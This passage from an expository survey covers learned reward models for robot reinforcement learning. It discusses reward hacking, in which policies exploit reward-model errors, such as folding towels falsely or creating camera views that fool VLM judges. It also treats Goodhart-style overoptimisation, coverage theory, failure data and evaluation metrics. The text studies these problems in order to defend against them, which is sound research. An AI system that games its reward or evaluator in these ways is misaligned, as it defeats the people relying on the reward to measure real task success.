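In all three tasks, the learned reward is higher for the worse policy. The reinforcement learning algorithm therefore worked as intended, and the error is in the reward.

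In the training data for the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the model had too few examples to learn how the reward should change behind it. Let d be the distance in centimetres from mouth to spoon, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The reward should be highest when d is zero, as with −|d|, but the model learned something closer to −d. The two formulas agree in front of the mouth, but 10 cm behind it −|d| gives −10 while −d gives +10, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

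Tien and colleagues also varied the possible causes one at a time.

In the reaching task, joint speed has no direct effect on the true reward, but fast movement happened to be slightly more common in good attempts. So the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it far faster than in any training example. Removing irrelevant measurements from the model's input improved the policy almost in proportion to the number removed. This didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature, the spoon's position, was the relevant one.

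**Label noise.** In experiments with several kinds of simulated imperfect annotator, including one who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, the reward models' test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

**Hidden state.** In a robot feeding task, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe everything relevant, including the food. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it also couldn't observe the food, so only the reward model needed that information.

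Scratching failed even with perfect labels, no irrelevant features and all the relevant measurements. A good scratch depends on contact, force and movement since the last contact, and the network did not learn to combine them. Performance improved sharply once the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

Several of these difficulties affect video reward models at once. Every frame contains irrelevant detail, and the camera does not capture forces or anything the robot's arm blocks from view. Researchers cannot simply delete the irrelevant features from an image the way Tien and colleagues deleted joint speeds.

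Better-chosen comparisons can help separate a relevant feature from one that merely accompanies it. To test this, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small gridworlds, simple worlds made of square cells. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water that ripples as it moves. The agent usually stops at the goal in the recordings, so calm water predicts success, and a policy trained on that pattern can learn to stand still anywhere.

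The method selects the comparisons expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most, and ranks all the attempts. In the simplest world, the average return rose from 12.9 to 18.1, mainly because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. Two of the six tasks showed little or no gain, and the evidence is modest, with only five runs per task. The method can also choose only among existing recordings, so if the agent never stands still away from the goal in any of them, no comparison can show that calm water is not the aim.

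### Rewards that work only once

A policy that does well during training doesn't prove that its reward model is good. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained a reward model and a policy together, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. Every reward model received 2,000 comparisons, but they varied how long the original policy practised between batches, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total.

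With more practice, the original policies ran better and the new ones ran worse. This is unlikely to be chance, because the experiment included ten reward models for each amount of practice and five new policies for each model. McKinney and colleagues suggest that after 8 million steps nearly all the labelled clips show good running. The original policy no longer needs guidance on how to get from stumbling to running, but a new policy starts out stumbling, and the reward model has few examples of that stage to learn from.

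A second experiment shows how undeserved rewards can attract a new policy. An agent in a gridworld with two connected rooms earned up to 10 points per step for staying in one of them. The original policy rarely visited the other room, so the labels hardly covered it, and the reward network gave very high scores to some cells there. Some new policies went to those cells and earned almost no true reward.

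Averaging five reward models trained on different samples of the comparisons solved the problem in this gridworld. Suppose one model gives 20 to an empty cell in the unvisited room and the other four give it 0. The average is 4, so a cell truly worth 10 is still more attractive. With averaging, every new policy did at least as well as the original one, and the original policies' performance barely changed. Averaging works because the models make different mistakes, so it would not correct the feeding error if all five had learned −d from the same kind of data.

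More practice between batches did no clear harm in another, smaller gridworld, so the HalfCheetah result may not hold everywhere. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward function. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, new policies trained on the corrected rewards were nearly optimal. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the correction. The paper therefore recommends training a new policy for about as many steps as the correction used.

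These findings matter for general reward models such as Robometer, which developers train once, freeze, and then use to train many policies. Those policies are more like the new policies in these experiments than the original ones.

### When more training makes the policy worse

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain geometrically why the true reward can rise at first and then fall while the predicted reward keeps rising.

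We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards and summing gives the policy's expected return. The frequencies can't take arbitrary values, because a robot can't do two things at once. If each policy is a point with these frequencies as coordinates, the possible policies fill a region with flat sides, and training moves the point in whichever direction raises predicted reward fastest.

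In a simplified example, a robot has 60 minutes to divide between two actions. It can fold a towel properly, which takes two minutes, or smooth the top of a crumpled towel so that it looks folded, which takes one. The reward model gives 1 for either, but the true reward counts only proper folds.

| Stage of training | Proper folds | Fake folds | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
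| Robot is idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The hour is full | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Training ends | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

While the robot has spare time, the most direct way to raise predicted reward is to add proper and fake folds equally, which also raises the true reward. At 20 of each, the hour is full. From then on, predicted reward can rise only if the robot replaces proper folds with fakes, fitting two fakes in the time of each proper fold. If a fake took three minutes instead of one, the time limit would favour proper folds, so reaching a limit does not always do harm. The reward model in this example is wrong about fakes from the beginning, so true reward can collapse without the robot entering an unfamiliar situation.

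Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. Treat each reward function as an arrow, and let θ be the largest angle that the learned and true rewards could plausibly differ by. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies identically. Training should stop when

gain in predicted reward ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the learned reward's arrow

In the towel example, the learned reward is the arrow (1, 1), with length 1.41, and the true reward is (1, 0). The angle between them is 45°, which gives a threshold of 1. The gain per unit of distance is 1.41 until the hour is full, then falls to 0.45, below the threshold, so training stops with 20 proper folds. This avoids the collapse, although the best policy would make 30. If the researchers had wrongly assumed an angle of at most 10°, the threshold would be 0.25, and training would continue until no proper folds were left.

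In 30,400 tests in small simulated worlds, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The imperfect rewards were mixtures of the true reward and a random one, so this figure doesn't predict how often video reward models fail. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule also requires an upper limit on the reward model's error, which is hard to establish for a robot. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle between the true and imperfect rewards from the training data or from a sample of expert judgements.

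### Policies that exploit strong vision-language models

A large pretrained VLM encodes much more knowledge about the world than the small networks in these experiments, but policies exploit its mistakes too. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used several models as the only source of reward on 40 tasks, including picking up objects, opening drawers and pressing buttons. The tasks came from four simulation benchmarks and one real robot setup. The robot started with random movements and had no demonstrations.

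The robot reached a success rate of at least 50% on 7 of the 40 tasks with rewards from GPT-5, and on 5 tasks with rewards from the better of two Gemini models. Specialised reward models, including Robometer and RoboReward, produced almost no success outside one of the simulation benchmarks. Most of these models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

To find out why policies failed, the researchers compared the highest progress the reward model predicted with the highest true reward the policy achieved. With GPT-5 and Gemini, predicted progress was often high while true success was close to zero. In one case, GPT-5 described a cabinet drawer as fully open and gave 100% progress although the robot had not done the task. The models also misclassified hidden objects as lifted and grippers close to an object as grasping it, and policies learned to create the views that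 led to these errors.

Schroeder and colleagues responded by training their own reward model, SOLE-R1, from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. At each step, it writes a short description of what has changed since the previous step and whether the change helps, then gives a progress score. In the first stage of training, the model learned to reproduce 4 million written explanations, of which 1.2 million described progress in 41,000 robot videos. The second stage used reinforcement learning to reward accurate progress scores, because the score is a small part of each answer and the first stage gives it little weight.

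To create realistic failures, the researchers inserted random actions into successful simulated demonstrations. After a mistake, the robot either stopped or returned to the task. The simulator recorded the distances between the gripper, object and goal, which provided correct progress labels even after a mistake. This was impossible for real videos, so the researchers played short stretches of them backwards.

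With SOLE-R1, the robot reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks. When it failed, the predicted reward was usually low, so the reward correctly reflected the failure but gave the policy too little guidance to improve. The paper also reports a manual review of 100 attempts, which assigned each failure a main cause.

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
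| Success reported that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Brief event missed, such as a latch opening | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| State of a partly hidden object unclear | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Promising appearance scored as progress | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The researchers then retrained SOLE-R1 without some of its components. Removing the written explanations made its scores flatter and noisier, and policies learned less. Removing the attempts containing random actions substantially increased reward hacking, even though the training data still included reversed videos. Many developers use reversed videos as a substitute for failures, but a success played backwards shows an object moving away from its goal, not a gripper hovering next to a handle without pulling it.

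The SOLE-R1 model still fell short on 16 tasks. *SOLE-R1* warns that policies can exploit the model's remaining errors in unfamiliar situations, and recommends separate safety limits and monitoring for physical robots.

### Lowering the reward for unfamiliar behaviour

A reward model can also learn from the robot's own attempts without anyone labelling them. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model on successful videos. The model takes a starting frame, the current frame and a goal frame, and predicts how far the task has advanced, with elapsed time as the label. Once the robot starts practising, the model continues to train on two sources.

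- For frames from the successful videos, the target is still the elapsed-time label.
- For frames from the robot's recent attempts, the target is 0.9 times the model's current prediction.

If the model gives 0.80 to a towel draped over the camera, the target is 0.72. Once the prediction reaches 0.72, the next target is 0.65, and so on. The score for a properly folded towel falls less because similar frames in the successful videos keep raising it. The researchers call this push-back.

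PROGRESSOR was tested on six simulated Meta-World tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task and five training runs. It beat five other methods on most tasks. It learned drawer opening and hammering within a tenth of the allotted training, with higher rewards than the other methods reached. Removing the push-back hurt performance most on hammering and door opening. On the drawer and reaching tasks, the version without push-back still beat all the other methods, so part of the advantage comes from the progress model itself.

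On the reaching task, performance declined as training went on, and the decline was smaller without push-back. The researchers suspect that the robot soon behaved much like the expert but its attempts kept pushing the scores down. The method treats every attempt by the robot as inferior, an assumption that stops being reasonable once the robot succeeds. It would also penalise a good solution that the demonstrations don't contain.

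Another defence is to reduce the reward when the model is uncertain. PROGRESSOR predicts a range of progress values instead of a single number and subtracts a penalty that grows with the width of that range. *RARM*, the 2026 paper on reward models for robot arms, withholds reward when the model's confidence is low. This helps when a score is little more than a guess, but it can't catch a confident mistake, such as GPT-5's report that the drawer was fully open. A reward can also be too cautious. SOLE-R1 gave low scores when objects were partly hidden, so the robot sometimes received little reward when it was close to succeeding.

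Developers can also restrict the policy instead of changing the reward. Dreamer 4 penalised its policy for departing from the recorded players' behaviour, and in the dish-rack experiment the robot could only choose among movements its pretrained policy already produced. Such limits keep the policy near situations the data cover, and the next section explains when this comes with a guarantee.

A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour can itself be hacked. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate how far the policy had moved from the reward model's training data, and subtracted a penalty based on that estimate. The policies became even worse, because they could exploit the classifier's errors as well as the reward model's. Dreamer 4's penalty avoids this weakness because it compares the action probabilities of two policies, which the program can compute directly. There is therefore no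 additional learned estimate to exploit.

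## What must the training data cover?

Suppose that 1% of the frames in a training set show a towel draped over the camera, and that the reward model gives these frames 1 although the true reward is 0. If the model is right about all the other frames, its average error on the data is only 0.01. But once a policy drapes the towel over the camera and leaves it there, every frame shows the towel, so the model's error is 1 at every step.

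A short calculation gives the general rule. Let J(π) be the true reward that a policy π earns per step on average, and let Ĵ(π) be the reward the model predicts for it. Call the best policy π* and the learned policy π̂, and assume that training has found the policy with the highest predicted reward. The regret, meaning the true reward lost by using π̂ instead of π*, is

regret = J(π*) − J(π̂)

= [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

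≤ (reward error under π*) + (reward error under π̂)

The second line only adds and subtracts the predicted rewards. Its middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher predicted reward than π̂, so the third line drops it. The reward error under a policy is the average gap between predicted and true reward in the situations the policy visits.

The concentrability coefficient C(π) links these errors to the data. It is the largest ratio between how often π visits a situation and how often the data contain it. No error can count more than C(π) times as heavily under the policy as it does in the data, so

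reward error under π ≤ C(π) × average error on the data

For the policy that covers the camera, C is 100% ÷ 1% = 100, so the error is 100 × 0.01 = 1. A careful folding policy might visit no situation more than three times as often as it appears in the data, which limits its error to 0.03. The bound on the regret is then 0.03 + 1 = 1.03, and nearly all of it comes from the learned policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this bound guarantees nothing. If the policy visits a situation that never appears in the data, C is infinite.

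The simplest way to get a useful bound is to keep the coefficient small for every policy that training might produce. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines the coefficient this way, as the largest ratio that any policy in a given class reaches at any time step. The data must then include every situation a policy could bring about, such as towels on the floor or wrapped around the gripper. With 1,000 equally common situations in the data, the coefficient is at most 1,000.

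Video can sometimes meet this requirement even though hardly any frame occurs twice, because images of the same situation need not count separately. In a video game, for example, a fairly small number of hidden states may determine what happens next. Xie and colleagues point out that the best achievable coefficient then depends on the number of hidden states, not the number of possible images, so a thousand pictures of the same dropped towel count as one well-covered situation. The argument assumes that a hidden state produces the same range of images whoever made the recording, so it fails if the camera angle or gripper changes.

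### Assuming the worst about rare situations

Collecting data that covers every possible policy is impractical for a robot laboratory, but pessimism reduces the requirement to covering one good policy. A pessimistic learner keeps every reward function that fits the data well and scores each policy by the lowest return that any of them gives it. For example, a neat fold scores 0.85 if the data narrow its reward to between 0.85 and 0.95, while a blocked camera scores 0 if any reward from 0 to 1 would fit the data.

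Let L(π) be this lowest score, and let π̂ now be the policy with the highest L. Then

regret = J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π*)

The first step holds because the true reward is one of the functions that fit the data, so L(π̂) can't be higher than the true return J(π̂). The second step holds because no policy has a higher L than π̂. The remaining expression involves only the best policy. If every function in the set has an average error of at most 0.01 on the data, and C(π*) is 3, the regret is at most 0.03 instead of 1.03.

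The same steps work with any other policy in place of π*, so the learner does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover. However, it may ignore a better method of folding that nobody recorded.

Restricting the learned policy also controls the second term, and many of the systems in earlier sections do this. If a rule prevents π̂ from visiting any situation more than five times as often as it appears in the data, C(π̂) is at most 5. Most systems limit the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead, which can stay small even when a ratio is large because it is an average. Suppose an action makes up 0.01% of the data and the new policy chooses it 10% of the time. The ratio is 1,000, but the divergence is only 0.6.

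It also matters which policy the new one has to stay close to. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study this for language models trained on comparisons of answers, where the starting model often did not write the answers in the dataset. They construct a case with three choices, in which the best one makes up more than half of the data and a poor one appears about once. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, an annotator picks the worse of two choices 27% of the time when their rewards differ by 1, so the single label on the poor choice may well be wrong. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that several standard methods then give the poor choice too much weight. With a probability of at least about 10%, the resulting policy loses over 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and this can happen even if it stays close to the starting model.

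Keeping a new policy close to an old one helps most when the old policy also produced the labelled data. Dreamer 4 meets this condition because its penalty keeps its policy close to a clone of the players whose recordings also trained its reward head. The dish-rack experiment doesn't meet it, because the robot's pretrained policy and reward model were trained on different datasets.

### Coverage for comparisons

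In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove a guarantee for pessimistic learning from comparisons between whole trajectories. The basic version of their algorithm assumes that the learner knows how actions change the environment.

1. Fit a reward function to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, as with the Bradley-Terry loss.
2. Keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the best one.
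3. For each policy, compute its expected reward minus the average reward of some reference trajectories, and take the lowest result over all the functions kept.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest result is highest.

The subtraction in step 3 is necessary because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward. Without a reference, the lowest score would be arbitrary. Zhan and colleagues recommend using one of the two sources of compared trajectories as the reference. With high probability, the learned policy is then at least as good as the behaviour in that source.

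For N comparisons, the regret relative to any target policy is at most

constant × C × κ × √(D / N)

Here D grows with the variety of reward functions the model can represent, which for a linear model is roughly the number of parameters. Halving the regret takes four times as many comparisons. The factor κ is large if some trajectories are so much better than others that annotators nearly always agree. Their answers then show which trajectory is better but little about how much better. If total rewards range from 0 to 3, κ is 22, and if they range from 0 to 6, κ is 405. These are worst-case figures, but they are a reason to include comparisons between attempts of similar quality.

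C measures how well the comparisons cover the target policy. Each *whole* trajectory has a ratio of how often the policy produces it to how often it appears in the data, and C is at most the square root of the largest such ratio. C can be much smaller if the reward function is simple. For example, a reward that depends only on the final frame requires coverage only of final frames.

The training data must cover combinations of steps, not just each step separately. Suppose a task consists of two folds, each neat or sloppy, and every recording contains one neat fold and one sloppy one. Each kind of fold appears in half of the recordings at each step, so the coefficient per step is only 2. Annotators judge the recordings equally good, as they would whether neat or sloppy folds were better, because every recording has one of each. The learner can't find out from any number of these comparisons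 whether two neat folds beat two sloppy ones. Comparing these recordings with ones that have two neat folds would settle it.

Zhan and colleagues prove that in some problems with good coverage at every step, no algorithm can get the regret below a fixed level, however much data it has. They also show that the coefficient for whole trajectories can be much larger than the per-step coefficient. If the per-step coefficient is 2 and a trajectory has ten steps, the coefficient for whole trajectories can reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

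In collections of robot video, the steps in each recording may well be mostly good or mostly bad, because skilled operators do most steps well and weak policies do most steps badly. Recordings that mix the two, such as a good grasp followed by a bad placement or a bad start followed by a recovery, help the model learn which step mattered.

### One label for a whole attempt

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate what it costs to label only the total reward of each attempt. They assume that a single policy made all the recordings and that its choices depend only on the current state. This rules out bundles like the neat and sloppy folds, so coverage per step is enough. For attempts of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, their algorithm needs a number of recordings on the order of

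H⁴ × C / ε²

where C is the per-step coefficient of the best policy and ε is the acceptable regret over a whole attempt. Doubling the length of the task therefore takes 16 times as much data. If the acceptable regret doubles too, because the user is willing to lose the same share of the total, it takes four times as much.

No other algorithm can improve on the powers of H and ε. To prove this, Ren and Xie construct a task in which the labels are noisy and match the total reward only on average. The task is otherwise easy, because each action has a predictable effect, there are only two actions at each step, and C is at most 2. Even so, the number of recordings has to grow as H⁴ / ε². When the data include the reward at every step, the known lower limit is H³ / ε². The extra factor of H comes from compressing many rewards into one number. To learn whether one action in a hundred was slightly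 better, the learner has to detect its effect in a noisy total to which 99 other actions also contribute. When the labels are comparisons between two attempts, the number of recordings grows with H in the same way, apart from constants that depend on how decisive the comparisons are.

The growth is far worse if every step must succeed. In a task of 20 steps, for example, each step might have one right and one wrong option. If the recorded policy chooses at random, it takes the right option half the time at each step, so C is only 2. But only about one recording in a million (2²⁰) ends in success. The rest are all labeled "failure", whether the robot made one mistake or twenty. Ren and Xie prove that any algorithm may need on the order of 2^H recordings for such tasks.

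Labelling a folded towel with only a yes or no poses much the same problem. Labelling separate stages helps by distinguishing a failure at step 19 from a failure at step 1. Demonstrations help by putting the complete successful sequence in the data, so the learner doesn't have to find it by a one-in-a-million chance.

### How far this applies to video

All these proofs assume that the model can represent the true reward. This assumption fails for a video model if the reward depends on something the camera doesn't show. The simulated feeding robot from the previous section spilled the food because its reward model couldn't observe the food, and more recordings of the same kind would not have helped.

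The proofs for comparisons also assume that people choose according to a known formula and that the recordings are independent samples from fixed sources. These assumptions can fail in practice, because annotators may interpret a task differently and laboratories record the same table hundreds of times. Ren and Xie also assume completeness, which means that the value network can represent, at least approximately, the result of every update the algorithm might make to it.

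The largest gap is that Robometer and RoboReward aren't pessimistic. Zhan and colleagues say the search in steps 3 and 4 is computationally hard in general, and suggest replacing the strict limit on reward functions with a penalty. The two models use neither the search nor the penalty. They output the score that best fits their training data, so data that covers one good policy doesn't protect their users, and both terms of the regret bound matter.

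In other respects, the theorems' coverage requirements are too strict. A network that has learned what a dropped cup looks like may recognise a dropped towel, even though the coefficient for an unseen towel is infinite. Nobody can compute the coefficient for a large video collection. The theory is most useful for identifying what kind of recording is missing, which for most robot datasets is recordings of failure. An ordinary reward model needs such examples to learn that a failure is bad, while a pessimistic learner can treat an unfamiliar failure as bad by default.

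### Real failures

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that robotics lacks "bad" data for practical reasons. Language models can easily produce any amount of toxic or illogical text, but a robot has to fail in real time and may break something. Researchers who train policies by imitation also often discard the failures they do have.

To measure the effect, they tested three reward models on recordings from RoboArena, the collection of policy trials that people had scored. The models were ReWiND, a small network trained on demonstrations and artificial failures; GVL, which prompts GPT-5 to score shuffled frames; and Robo-Dopamine. They measured how often each model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the person had. For picking up and placing objects, the rankings matched in 72% to 77% of cases. The match rate fell to the low-to-mid 60s for pouring and reorienting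 objects, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers added up each attempt's rewards over all frames, which can favour a slow attempt over a quick one, so part of the disagreement may come from the scoring.

In one recording, a robot had to lift a lid off a bowl without touching the bowl. It lifted the lid but knocked it against the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards. In another, a robot poured nuts onto a plate and many landed beside it, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. In both cases the robot's main movement looked like progress, and training mostly on successes does little to teach a model to track anything else.

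Tian and colleagues then included examples of failure in GVL's input, without retraining it. Adding videos of real failures to the written descriptions brought its rankings closer to people's and reduced serious false successes. A modest number of examples was enough, though the experiment covered only one of the three models.

### Made-up failures

Many developers have to work with demonstrations and therefore turn successes into failures. There are three common methods.

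A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success if the instruction was to do that, a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues had one model describe each video and other models propose instructions for which the video would earn a given grade. A final check discarded examples whose grade didn't fit. Training on the same video with different instructions teaches the reward model to use the instruction when grading.

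The team also clipped successful videos at early, middle and late points and kept the original instruction, so each clip shows an attempt that stops before the task is done.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) plays a video forwards to a random point and then backwards for a random number of frames. If the robot grips a cup, playing the grip backwards looks like dropping it. When a 100-frame video reverses at frame 60 and runs back for 20 frames, the progress labels rise to 0.60 and then fall to 0.40. The model learns to match these labels by squared error. Videos paired with an unrelated instruction get a label of 0 throughout.

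*ReWiND* addresses the risk that a reward model trained only on successes will give high scores to failures once a robot starts practising. It rewinds videos of successes to imitate failures, which requires no new recordings and so works on any existing collection. It trained its reward model on about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus a subset of the Open X-Embodiment collection. Practice with rewards from this model improved the success rate of a pretrained two-armed robot fivefold, although a person still had to confirm each success.

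Rewinding a video of a success produces only failures that look like the success in reverse. It doesn't produce others, such as a cup tipping over and rolling away while the hand carries on. Some rewound videos also show physically impossible events, such as spilled water flowing back into a glass. Zhang and colleagues consider these videos harmless because a robot will never produce such events.

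Lee and colleagues measured what made-up failures contribute by retraining the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward without them. The table gives the average error in grades, which range from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any made-up failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Without made-up failures in the training data, the model's only bad examples come from RoboArena, which uses a single type of robot. The model still does as well on that robot, but on the benchmark as a whole it does worse than always answering 3 would if all grades were equally common. Every training video from the other robots had a grade of 5, so the model had no examples of failure on them. What it learned from natural failures on one robot evidently did not transfer to the rest.

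The table is weaker evidence that made-up failures prepare a model for real ones. Outside RoboArena, the benchmark's failures were made the same way as the training failures, by changing instructions and clipping videos, so the model was tested on the kind of example it had trained on. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, adding made-up failures to the training data did not improve results.

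Robometer's tests in unfamiliar settings do use real failures. The table gives fuller results for the three versions Liang and colleagues compared. The rank agreement τ is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect order. Without ties, a τ of 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order.

| Training | Rank agreement τ | Gap between successes and failures | Correlation with time on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
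| Progress and success only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| With comparisons | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| With failed attempts as well | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

The gap is the difference in average final score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparisons in the second row came only from wrong instructions and rewound videos, so the result shows that made-up failures help with real ones. Adding real failures gives a smaller but clear further improvement. The last column hardly changes, so anyone who tested these models only on successful videos would have concluded that failure data made no difference.

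A smaller experiment in simulation gave the same ranking. The model was trained on 1,709 successful demonstrations and tested on tasks it had not seen. Adding comparisons raised τ from 0.63 to 0.74, and adding 1,929 failed attempts raised it to 0.92. On two of the new tasks, robots also learned fastest with rewards from the version trained with failed attempts.

Failures from the user's own setting help even more. On a separate collection of robot failures and corrections, Robometer's τ rose from 0.44 to 0.80 after further training on recordings from that collection.

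### Choosing what to label next

Annotators can't label everything, so the system has to select clips for them. It can target gaps in the data by picking clips on which the predictions of several reward models differ, but Christiano and colleagues found that this sometimes worked worse than picking clips at random. Predictions can differ on a clip that shows behavior no sensible policy would produce, and models trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction.

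Labelling the current policy's attempts is a more direct way to reduce the second term of the regret bound. If a quarter of the labelled data comes from that policy, the policy can't visit any situation more than four times as often as it appears in the data, so its coefficient is at most 4. This limit is guaranteed only until the policy changes, so labelling has to continue during training.

For dangerous situations this is a poor method, since a robot would have to knock over the kettle before anyone could label it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed labelling imagined behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a world model and then searches it for four kinds of clip:

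- clips on which several reward models disagree;
- clips with the highest predicted reward, which may expose reward hacking before a policy finds it;
- clips with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of danger;
- clips unlike any that already have labels.

The user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the reward models train on the answers, and the search starts again.

In one experiment with ReQueST, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during training and close to the trap in the final test. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Methods that labelled only the agent's real movements never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues created the gap between training and test deliberately, and a program supplied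 the labels, so the experiment shows that the idea works but not how well it would work with human labels.

The search also has to balance surprise against realism. In the map task, it worked only when it could generate positions that the agent could not reach from its usual start. In a car-racing game, it worked best when every generated clip followed the world model's predictions. People may not be able to judge a clip that makes no physical sense.

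*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with human annotators and a three-dimensional game. The agent had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

1. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours steering through the arena to supply video for the world model. Their instructions were to explore and not just to collect apples, because the world model had to cover the whole space.
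2. A contractor drew reward curves for 500 imagined clips with random movements, which took eight hours.
3. The system searched for 100 clips with the highest predicted reward and 100 with the lowest, and a contractor spent two hours drawing curves for those.
4. The agent planned its moves with the two models.

The agent collected two of the three apples on average. Counting the contractors' own accidents, the procedure involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of those falls happened while the contractors were exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues repeated the whole process without the recordings that contained accidents, the finished agent was about as safe as before. Annotators could apparently mark approaching the edge as bad without seeing a fall.

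The reward curves rose as the agent came closer to an apple, so the best policy under them was to stand next to one forever. Covering more situations in the training data would not have fixed this, because the labels themselves rewarded the wrong thing. The team instead added a programmed bonus for the moment when an apple disappeared.

With ReQueST, coverage also depends partly on the world model's training data. A world model trained only on successful folds may not be able to generate a realistic spill, in which case the annotator will never have one to label.

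### A list for collecting data

For a task such as folding a towel, these results suggest recording and labelling the following.

- Complete successes, done in more than one way. The guarantees above all require the data to cover at least one good policy, and a single style of folding makes every other style look suspicious.
- Near misses. A towel with one corner sticking out should be in the data next to a properly folded one, and so should a gripper that closes just beside the edge. Clipped videos supply unfinished attempts but not these.
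- The wrong task done well, for instance a neat fold when the instruction was to put the towel in the basket. Changing the instruction on an existing video is enough, and some of the new instructions should differ from the right one by a single detail, such as a colour.
- Progress that the robot undoes, with and without a recovery. Rewound videos are a start, but drops, spills and collisions have to be real or come from a good simulator.
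- Every camera position, robot and kind of lighting that the reward model will meet, with successes *and* failures for each. Otherwise the model may learn that one camera means failure. Even large general models are uneven here: Gemini 3 Pro was off by 0.4 grades on one of the Berkeley robot datasets in RoboReward's benchmark and by 1.4 on another.
- The states that the optimiser will reach. These include the clumsy attempts of an untrained policy, which a later policy trained from scratch will repeat, and the current policy's attempts with the highest predicted reward. Where an attempt would be dangerous, annotators can label an imagined one. This part of the collection needs new recordings whenever the policy changes.

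## How can a learned reward be tested before it is used?

The easiest test is to run the reward model on recordings outside its training data and compare its scores with people's. Researchers usually summarize the comparison as a single number, using one of several metrics. A model can do well on any of these metrics and still train a bad policy.

### Four common measures

The mean absolute error, used in the RoboReward benchmark, doesn't show which attempts a model gets wrong. Suppose three failed attempts are graded 1 and two successful ones are graded 5. One model predicts 2, 2, 2, 4 and 4, and another predicts 1, 1, 5, 5 and 4. Both are off by one grade on average. The first scores every success above every failure, but the second gives one failure a 5, and a policy may learn to repeat that failure.

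One test, often called value-order correlation, correlates the progress a model predicts for each frame of a successful recording with the frame's position. Suppose a robot grips a cup, drops it, grips it again and puts it on a shelf, and the right scores for five evenly spaced frames are 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. A model that outputs exactly these scores gets a correlation of 0.76, while one that counts frames without using the images gets 1. Figures from different papers may also not be comparable, because papers compute the measure differently. Liang and colleagues correlate the scores themselves with time, whereas *ProgressFlip* (2026) adds up the scores between pairs of frames and compares the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the time gaps.

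Kendall's τ (tau) measures rank agreement among several attempts at the same task:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

If a failed attempt ends with a score of 0.5, a partial success with 0.3 and a full success with 0.9, two pairs are in the right order and one is not, so τ = (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. τ ignores the size of the differences between scores, so final scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 for the same three attempts would give a perfect τ of 1, even though a little noise would change their order.

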